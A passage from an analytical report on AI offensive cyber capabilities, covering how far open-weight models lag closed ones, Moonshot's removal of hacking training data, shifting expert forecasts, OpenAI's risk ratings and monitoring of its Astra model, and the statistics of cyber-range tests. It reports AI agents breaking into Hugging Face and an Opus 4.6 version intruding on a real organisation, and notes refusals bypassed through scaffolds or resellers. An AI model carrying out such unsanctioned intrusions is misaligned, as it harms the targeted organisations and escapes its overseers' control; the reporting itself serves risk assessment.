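K3 was three or five months behind closed models on this range, depending on whether a closed model has to match its 17 steps or only come close. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in February, five months before K3, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April, three months before. The one-step difference between Opus 4.6 and K3 could easily be luck.

K3 did worse at writing exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but K3's score came entirely from partial progress, as it never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code they like. The most capable models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to CAISI.

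The American models achieved these results with their safeguards off, whereas K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. K3 may therefore be more useful than the stronger American models to a criminal who can't get past their safeguards.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended company network on their own. That seems right when the attacker already has a foothold in the network.

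### Why the estimates differ

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks, on which GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
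| AISI, 2025 | several, January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Much of the difference comes from the kind of task, because open-weight models are closer to the frontier on short, self-contained tasks than on long operations. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that they mostly have the security knowledge but are less reliable and efficient over a long attack, and worse at adapting after setbacks. AISI considers its range result weaker evidence than its result on narrow tasks, because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks.

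An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found that open-weight models are almost twice as far behind on private benchmarks as on public ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. But testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and according to the analysis, poor hosting can make these models look worse than they are. AISI also used outside hosts and made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

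An open-weight model doesn't change after its release, while closed models keep improving, so the gap widens until the next open-weight release. AISI's figures compare release dates, so they measure the gap when it is narrowest. On an ordinary day, defenders can expect the best downloadable model to be somewhat further behind than those figures indicate.

It isn't clear whether open-weight models lag more in hacking than in other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months on its index of general ability for the first part of 2026, which is shorter than the lag it found in cyber skills. But CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber skills, where it matched a model from February, than in overall ability, where it matched one from December.

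Each estimate is based on so few models that the apparent narrowing of the lag since 2025 is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months is consistent with either of AISI's ranges. In all of the estimates, the lag is well under a year.

The defence contractor Booz Allen ranks models instead of estimating how far some lag behind others. Its "Cyber Weapon Index" averages a score for finding flaws in software with a score for how far a model gets in an attack, from first access to full control of a network. In the October update, Booz Allen (2026) ranked the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash seventh, with an attack score of 70. The highest attack score for an American model was 86, and the previous highest for a Chinese model was 47.

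These figures come from Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cybersecurity services to the US government, and the government has an obvious interest in how Chinese models compare. The index also reflects both a model's ability to attack and its willingness to do so. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack where Booz Allen lacked special access, so their rankings may be poor evidence of what they could do. But a ranking that penalises refusals is arguably a better guide to what criminals can use today than one that ignores them.

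### Taking hacking out of the training data

If people can remove safeguards from an open-weight model, its developer could instead try not to teach it hacking. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

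Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to write an exploit that runs arbitrary code. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

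The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker would hardly notice. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks. The cuts removed fewer than ten of the 57 percentage points that further training would otherwise have added.

The likely explanation is that writing an exploit is mostly programming. It requires reading unfamiliar code, working out exactly what it does with unexpected input, and testing one idea after another. A model that learns to do this from ordinary software can apply it to exploits. Removing the skill more thoroughly might make the model worse at programming, which is what most customers want it for.

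Still, this was one attempt with one method. Moonshot cut data from two later stages of training, and filtering the text that a model learns from at the start might remove more. The test also covers only exploits for flaws that the model already has a hint about, and the cuts might have a larger effect on finding unknown flaws or running a whole attack. The 81% figure also may not hold on other tests, since K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but fully exploited none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench.

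Moonshot said that it didn't want open-weight models to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier notes that outsiders can't check the comparison because it rests on an internal test. If other developers adopted the same rule, the lag between open and closed models would partly result from policy. But one company's restraint achieves little when attackers can choose another model, such as DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's own count.

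### Will the lag hold for the Astra models?

If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, models that anyone can download would match GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 model that took over Zero Energy, between January and April 2027. They would match GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, between March and June.

AISI warned against this kind of calculation in July. Its estimate compared open-weight models with closed models released up to February, before the big jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI said the estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

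Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An Epoch AI experiment in October supports the claim. Developers often publish a repair in a program's source code before the update reaches users. In the experiment, GLM-5.3 turned such repairs in Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

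Openly available models have caught up less on long attacks, and can evidently match a closed model at one skill months before they match it at an entire attack. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten. On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5.3's lag of 6 to 7 months puts it at the level closed models had reached in January or February, still short of Mythos Preview.

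The lag for the Astra models could be longer, because they advanced in original research during a long operation, and open-weight models are weakest at long operations. Governments may also intervene, as Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. But an open-weight model can also make a large jump. K3.1 Pro went from 33% to 81% on Moonshot's test in about three months, even with the hacking material removed.

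*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark suits the models of its time, so it is a mistake to use a single set to compare models from different periods. Once The Last Ones is saturated, an open-weight model that solves it will appear to have caught up, even if it would fail on anything harder. Testers would learn more by running GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Zero Energy. If both failed in December, the lag on hardened networks would be at least three months and still growing. If either succeeded, any attacker with enough hardware could already have a model of that ability, and no developer could withdraw it.

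## How did expert assessments change within six months, and why?

At the end of 2025, most experts doubted that any model could carry out a whole attack. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely in that period. On 16 December, Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* reported that fully autonomous attacks "remain out of reach". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* took the same view in February.

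Six months later, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its next model had reached the top of its risk scale. On 1 December, after AISI's tests on Zero Energy, Britain's NCSC published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

| Who | Earlier view | Later view |
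|---|---|---|
| NCSC | May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" | December 2026: "a major step change" in AI's ability to attack |
| News coverage | Axios, December 2025: fully autonomous attacks "remain out of reach" | July 2026: headlines announce the first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack |
| Irregular | Late 2025: models fall short of fully autonomous intrusions | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems, but not fully hardened ones |
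| Public bodies on long attacks | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February: AI "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" | CAISI, July 2026: four released closed models have finished a 32-step attack |
| AISI | April 2026: a model can attack small, weakly defended networks; unclear for well-defended ones | December 2026: two models have taken over a network with stronger controls |
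| OpenAI | December 2025: future models will probably pose a "high" risk | August 2026: cannot rule out "Critical" for Astra |

### The view at the turn of the year

The NCSC's 2025 forecast allowed a fair chance that it would be wrong, because "unlikely" on the fixed scale used by British intelligence analysts means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%. The agency expected AI mainly to make existing methods faster and cheaper, with the largest effect on finding and exploiting flaws. It also stated, without giving a probability, that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop".

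In late 2025, Irregular explained why models still needed people. The models were good at individual actions, such as writing a correct command or suggesting what to try next on a service. They had trouble keeping to a strategy over thousands of actions, remembering a network's layout and what they had already tried, and abandoning an approach that had failed. An agent like this might get into the clerk's laptop at Marlow Seafood, find a useful password, and forget it before reaching the machine it opens.

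The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave much the same reasons. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors without help. According to the report, nobody had reported a real-world, end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system.

The report acknowledged that the evidence was weak. Most tests covered isolated skills rather than whole attacks, and results varied widely with the difficulty of the test. One system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for secondary-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Testers could also underestimate a model by failing to elicit its full abilities. Outside groups using better scaffolds had reportedly found more ability in some models than pre-release tests had.

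Hardly anyone presented the limits as permanent. In the same article, Axios wrote that the prospect of fully autonomous attacks "now looks unavoidable", and described a Stanford experiment in which an AI agent beat nine of ten human researchers at finding bugs in a university network. Irregular wrote that it did not know how long the models' limitations would last. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find flaws and write exploits.

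### From years to months

The first clear break with this view came in April 2026, when AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own.

On 22 June, the Five Eyes intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued what Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) calls a rare joint statement. They expected advanced AI to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months." The NCSC's own forecast that month was more modest. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, it thought attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028.

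At first, experts did not see attacks increase as fast as software flaws were being found and fixed. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but experts still hadn't seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws people were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

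Three weeks later the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The two November statements may both be right. Attackers could have started using AI in attacks they would have carried out anyway, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total much. Victims also take time to discover and report an attack, so in early November the agency may not yet have been able to see the rise that began in September.

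The Five Eyes' forecast of "months" was about right, and some longer forecasts already look too slow. Horne also said the UK was likely to face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028 (ABC News, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, 2026). Before the end of November, Switzerland had confirmed that AI agents were used in three attacks on operators of its own infrastructure.

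The NCSC went further in its statement of 1 December than in its earlier ones, but it said the Zero Energy results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The agency considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic security standards. It also thought defenders could probably detect such attacks.

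Comparing this statement directly with the May 2025 forecast exaggerates how much the NCSC changed its mind, because the forecast was mostly about what attackers would do, while the December statement is mostly about what models can do. The NCSC could have been right in 2025 that criminals would keep people involved in their attacks and still be right in 2026 that they no longer have to.

### OpenAI's ratings

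OpenAI's ratings make the change easier to follow, because the company has applied one written scale to a series of models. It first published this scale, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- Without a person's help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened systems of critical importance and turn them into working exploits.
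- It can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

In the 2025 version of the framework, the level below, "High", already covered models that could automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. The step up to Critical therefore depends on judgements about how well defended the target is and whether the attack is novel. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or which defences make a target "hardened".

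In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its future models would probably reach the High level of risk, according to Axios. It later gave that rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. In November, about four months after Sol's release, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it Critical. Constantin reports that OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra to have met the Critical threshold too.

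"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard than "meets". OpenAI based its August statement on preliminary results from the previous few days and had reached its conclusion only the night before. Even so, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet satisfy stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger an interruption.

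The timing makes it hard to say how much of the change was due to the model. OpenAI had told the public 17 days earlier that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the incident could easily have made the company more cautious about borderline results. OpenAI also has mixed motives when it rates its own products, because a Critical rating forces it to spend more on security but also advertises a powerful model. This makes it useful that AISI found the Zero Energy results support the rating, though they mainly concern the second route to Critical.

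Other companies' thresholds don't correspond to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set one cyber threshold for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security, and another for a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. Anthropic's policy in 2025 set formal thresholds for other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for cyberattacks, which it treated as something to investigate and monitor.

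On these definitions, the same model could cross one company's threshold and stay well below another's. AISI found in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. That is close to DeepMind's 2024 description of autonomous attacks but falls short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires hardened targets. When a company announces that its model has crossed a threshold, the model may therefore be stronger than its rivals' models, or the company may have set a lower threshold.

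### What caused the revisions

Experts changed their minds partly because models improved, but also because testers let models run for longer and built harder tests, and because real attacks took place.

On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 with 100 million. About half of the roughly 12 extra steps came from giving an existing model more tokens, and about half from switching to a better model. Some of the apparent progress in early 2026 was therefore testers discovering what existing models could already do. However, a larger budget alone would not have changed the main conclusion, since Opus 4.6 never finished the range.

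New checkpoints of the same model also changed assessments, though this cause is less visible because the model's name stays the same. Mythos Preview had not completed the Cooling Tower range in April, but a newer checkpoint completed it a month later.

A harder test allowed AISI to draw a stronger conclusion by December. In April, it had no results from networks with serious defences, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against them. It later got results from one such network, Zero Energy, and interprets them as evidence of "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". The new test could instead have revealed an ability that models had already had for months, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the same network makes this unlikely. Running Mythos Preview on Zero Energy would help confirm whether the ability is new.

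Real incidents changed a different part of the assessment. The International AI Safety Report had stated that nobody had reported an end-to-end attack. Laboratory results could not have overturned that statement, because it concerned reports of real attacks, but the attack on Hugging Face did in July.

Some of the evidence existed months before anyone knew about it. In January 2026, before the International AI Safety Report came out, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's systems during a test. Anthropic found the case only months later, so the report could not have included it. The intrusion may not have been a complete attack, but it shows that such incidents can happen without being reported at the time.

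Publication adds a further delay. The most recent attack in the report's section on cyberattacks is GTG-1002, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, about three months before the report appeared. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by more than half in three months. AISI published its Zero Energy results less than three weeks after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI announced its August conclusion within a day. A large international review can't appear that quickly because many experts have to check and agree on the text. This makes it more reliable, but the situation has already changed by the time people read it.

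Larger budgets explain much of the shift in spring, and incidents explain why officials stopped treating autonomous attacks as hypothetical. Better models are the most important cause of the shift between April and December, since Sol and the Astra models faced the same network and only the Astra models took it over.

### A sudden jump or a long trend?

On 4 June 2026, Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, argued to a committee of the US Congress that the newest models' abilities continued a trend that had been visible for years and "should not have come as a surprise" (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The NCSC's phrase "step change", by contrast, suggests a sudden break.

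Part of the evidence is researchers' forecast in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. The leading models in early 2026 scored around 80%, slightly less than predicted, and Mythos Preview scored 93%, slightly more. Meserole also listed zero-days and other flaws that AI systems had found in real software: one in the summer of 2024, 15 in the spring of 2025, and about 20 that summer.

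The forecast is decent evidence that general programming ability grew about as fast as some experts expected. It is weaker evidence about hacking. Also, near the top of a scale, a small difference in score can mean a large difference in reliability. A model that goes from 80% to 93% fails 7% of the time instead of 20%.

The counts of flaws don't fit the argument well. By May 2026, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, about 80 times the 20 from the previous summer. But Anthropic searched on a far larger scale, so the increase doesn't prove there was a jump either.

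The Forum's members include the companies that build these models, and they may prefer to have progress described as gradual rather than sudden, because that makes new rules seem less urgent. Meserole recommended strengthening existing ways of sharing information instead of creating new institutions. But he also told Congress that it should be a "wake-up call" if the models had caught policymakers off guard.

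The two views are easier to reconcile than they appear, because a steady improvement in single steps can produce an abrupt change in whole attacks. If a model has the same, independent chance *p* of success at each of 32 steps, it finishes the whole attack with probability

*P* = *p*³².

A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes about 19%, and at 98% about 52%. A model can therefore look competent on single tasks but rarely complete the whole attack.

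Now suppose that progress is perfectly smooth, and that each new generation of models fails half as often per step as the one before.

| Generation | Success per step | Finishes all 32 steps | Finishes at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0.08% | 1% |
| Second | 90% | 3% | 29% |
| Third | 95% | 19% | 88% |
| Fourth | 97.5% | 44% | over 99% |
| Fifth | 98.75% | 67% | over 99% |

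A tester who uses short puzzles sees the success rate per step rise from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5% over four generations of models, with each gain smaller than the last. The gains in finished attacks grow over the same generations, from 3 percentage points to 16 and then 25. The chance that at least one model has finished the range rises from almost zero in the first generation to near certainty in the fourth. Meserole and the NCSC could therefore describe the same progress, Meserole as a trend and the NCSC as a step change.

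Real results on The Last Ones fit this account fairly well. In the simple model, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a failure rate of about 4.7% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps to about 2.4%. Failing half as often lets a model complete an attack twice as long with the same chance of success. On these rough numbers, the improvement was of ordinary size, about one generation's progress in the table, but it came early. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only about two months after Opus 4.6, whereas an improvement of this size would have taken nearly five months on AISI's February trend.

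### Where the simple model breaks down

The steps in a real attack vary in difficulty and depend on one another. The failure rates above imply that Opus 4.6 should have finished about 22% of its attempts and Mythos Preview about 46%, but Opus 4.6 finished none and Mythos Preview finished three of ten. Bad luck could explain some of the gap because the samples are small, but harder later steps are a likelier explanation. This fits the estimates of how long those steps take human experts. Retries make long attacks easier than the formula implies, while early mistakes that spoil later steps make them harder.

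The formula also assumes that the model has some chance of succeeding at every step. If one step requires something the model can't do at all, the model never finishes, however reliable it is on the others. A new model that has the missing ability may then succeed almost every time. This would be a real jump that the average success rate on the other steps would not have predicted.

The Zero Energy results look more like this second pattern. Sol never took over the network, while GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, did so in every run it completed. Suppose Sol's true chance of success was 5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 90%. If the models differed only in reliability per step, the failure rate per step would have had to fall by a factor of about 28, roughly regardless of the number of steps. That is almost five halvings, which would take almost two years at one halving every 4.7 months.

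More plausibly, Sol lacked a specific ability that the task required. That ability may have been original research, which AISI saw the Astra models carry out and had not seen in its ranges before. Even so, the ability could have grown gradually in earlier models without becoming good enough to affect the result. Sol might also have succeeded with more time or a larger token budget. The case for a jump is therefore stronger for Zero Energy than for The Last Ones, but not conclusive. Meserole testified three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so his testimony doesn't address this possible jump.

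### Were the earlier assessments wrong?

The International AI Safety Report's central claim was correct when it appeared. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month, never finished The Last Ones. Two months later, Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, which may still fall short of "reliably". By July the best models were finishing it six or seven times in ten, so the claim was out of date within five months.

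The explanation for the claim was more out of date than the claim itself, because the main obstacle it described was already weakening. The report and Irregular both stressed that agents lost track of long operations and failed to recover from mistakes, though Irregular had already noticed that the newest models were "beginning to close some of this gap". AISI and Irregular later found that models released from about November 2025 could make good use of much larger token budgets, which requires at least some ability to stay on track.

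In May 2025, the NCSC forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing the steps. If that counts as such an attack, an event the agency thought unlikely has happened. That alone doesn't make the forecast bad, because unlikely events, such as those with a 30% chance, still happen sometimes.

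The agency said without qualification that skilled attackers would need to stay involved. That statement has held up better as a description of how criminals work than as a claim about what AI could do. In the campaigns that Unit 42 studied this summer, people still broke in and set the objectives, and Google's "fully automated" case clearly covers only the early stages of an attack.

Much of the rest of the assessment was right. The agency expected AI to shorten the time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation, and to strengthen existing attack methods rather than create new ones. In November 2026 it found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Its 2025 warning that "Technical surprise is likely" was also true, but it gave organisations little to plan with because almost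 any outcome would fit it.

AISI said in April that it did not know how models would perform against good defences, so it has nothing to retract from then. But it misjudged how long Zero Energy would remain unsolved.

Meserole's view that nobody should have been surprised seems too harsh on all of them. In November 2025, the best available estimate for cyber tasks was AISI's doubling time of eight months. Extending that trend from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have put an 80% success rate on 20-hour tasks in late 2029. The trend assumed a small token budget and a high success rate, so it didn't predict when a model would first succeed by luck. But an expert who relied on it in December 2025 would have had good reason to think that a complete attack was years away.

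More often, the mistake was relying on an assessment for too long. A sentence such as "AI cannot reliably do this" has no expiry date, and an organisation may repeat it in its risk register long after the models it described are obsolete. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now says that any organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. The NCSC has also replaced its own assessment with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November 2026, which covers the period to 2028.

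## What does a test result say about the danger to real organisations?

The NCSC told organisations to revisit their risk assessments after two models took over a simulated network. That advice is sensible, but getting from "the model solved the test" to "Marlow Seafood is in danger" takes at least five premises:

1. The result is statistically sound, so a repeat of the test would come out much the same.
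2. The test resembles the networks that organisations actually run.
3. Attackers can get the model in the state in which the testers ran it.
4. The model gives attackers something they don't already have.
5. Defenders don't gain as much from the same models.

Someone who thinks each of the five premises is 80% likely, independently of the others, should put only a 33% chance on all five being true. This calculation is a little too strict, because most of the premises can be partly true. Evidence from real attacks also avoids much of this chain of premises, since a target such as Hugging Face is itself a real organisation. But most headlines about new models are based on tests rather than real attacks.

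### How much ten or twelve attempts can show

A success rate measured over ten attempts is a rough estimate, and a 95% exact confidence interval shows how rough. The lower end is the true rate at which a model would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the true rate at which it would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time. If a model succeeds in all *n* attempts, the lower end is the value of *p* for which

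*p*ⁿ = 0.025,

which for 12 attempts is about 74%.

| Model and range | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview (May), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
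| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Fisher's exact test estimates how often two equally good models would differ this much by luck. For the two versions of Mythos Preview, that is about 37% of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement on its own. Even the April gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which never finished, would arise between equally good models about 21% of the time. The average number of steps, 22 against 16, is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead, because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

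Other differences between models are unlikely to be due to chance. The newer Mythos version's lead over Opus 4.6 would occur by chance about once in a hundred times. The clearest contrast is on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if it had failed only three times, the contrast with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would occur by chance only once in 455 times. The two Astra models can't be ranked by success rate.

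The claim that a model *can* finish a range needs none of this. One genuine success is enough.

However, all of these intervals describe repeated attempts at the same network. For hardened networks in general, the sample size is one, and the same formula gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%. Running the test another hundred times on Zero Energy would barely help, because a model's repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way.

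Irregular's FrontierCyber is better in this respect because it has 226 challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of them (interval 32–45%) and Sol solved 15% (11–20%), so Astra's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But scores from different versions of FrontierCyber aren't directly comparable. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10%. The set of challenges had changed by the time Irregular tested Astra, so Irregular compared the two models on the same version. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's older one would make a 2.5-fold improvement look fourfold.

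### Ten professionals and an agent on a live network

Zero Energy had no security team, staff or cloud systems, and Zorz adds that AISI had to switch off some built-in Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. Testers can avoid such simplifications by using a real network, with its owner's permission.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. The researchers, mostly from Stanford, paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in it. Each professional received an ordinary student account, had access for four days and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers then gave the same job to several AI agents, including one they had built, called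 ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to other models, and a separate module checks their findings before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit. Participants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost part of the difficulty score.

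The better of two ARTEMIS versions combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It came second with 95.2 points, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The best human scored 111.4 and the next best 90.0. The agent's rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would still have come second on severity alone, and third on the number of valid findings, with nine.

The other version, which used only GPT-5, beat five of the ten, the fifth by 0.2 points. It cost $18 an hour. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. A claim that an agent beat nine out of ten at $18 an hour therefore combines figures from two different versions.

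The comparison between scaffolds is the most useful result for judging other tests. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in a simpler scaffold called CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. Cybench did not reveal this gap, probably because its tasks don't require an agent to divide its attention among thousands of machines.

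The live network also exposed weaknesses that have little to do with hacking skill. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool operated through a web page. ARTEMIS missed it because it struggled with graphical interfaces. But ARTEMIS exploited an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load the page. It also made more false reports than the professionals did, in one case mistaking a failed login for a successful one.

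Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten people are too few for a reliable ranking. More importantly, the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Like the cyber ranges, the study therefore can't show whether an agent would get past people who are trying to stop it. The participants also had to list flaws, which falls far short of stealing a database. Still, the agents used models from 2025, so an agent could probably find more today.

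The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial of frontier models for defending real systems. In weekly sessions over a month, teams from nine government organisations used the models to search the government's public code for flaws. The teams built their own tools. One tool sent each code repository through six AI stages, each of which challenged the previous one's conclusions, and a team member then checked the results by hand. Another ran ordinary scanners first and then had models investigate the findings.

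The teams reported 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding. They fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. Because the code had passed extensive checks before publication, this is good evidence that models can find real flaws that earlier reviews missed. But the 407 include weaknesses that the organisations already knew about and had contained, and the government hasn't said how many were new. The £13,000 also excludes staff time, and no team did the same work without AI for comparison.

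The UK government concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it, which is consistent with the gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent. This also makes it harder to forecast danger from a model's test score, because an attacker with an older model and a good scaffold may be more dangerous than one who simply has access to the newest model.

### A model that the public can't use

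AISI tested the Astra models, and Irregular tested Sol, with the safeguards off. Such a test measures the most a model could do for someone who has got past its safeguards. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can get, but a low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may only have refused. A government deciding how tightly to control a model needs the test with safeguards off. Marlow's owner, who wants to know what to expect next month, also needs the test with safeguards on and an estimate of how many attackers can get around the safeguards.

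A refusal rate measured in one product may not hold in another. In the university study, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, refused the task and found nothing. ARTEMIS used the same Claude model for much of its work and met no refusals. Lin and colleagues attribute this to differences in scaffolding and instructions.

Attackers can also get capable models in other ways. According to Martin, the NCSC blames the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks largely on freely available attack frameworks combined with cheap open-weight models or "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards off fairly represents what the public can access from the day of release.

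The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that controlled access may slow the spread of offensive abilities but is unlikely to last. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, most attackers will often have no access to a model with similar abilities when the headline appears, but will get it within a year. A company can use that time only if it treats the headline as an early warning, even when the model is restricted.

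### RAND's trial with 157 people

Even when attackers have the model, it adds to the danger only if they achieve more with it than they would without it. AISI funded a randomised trial of this question, which RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026.

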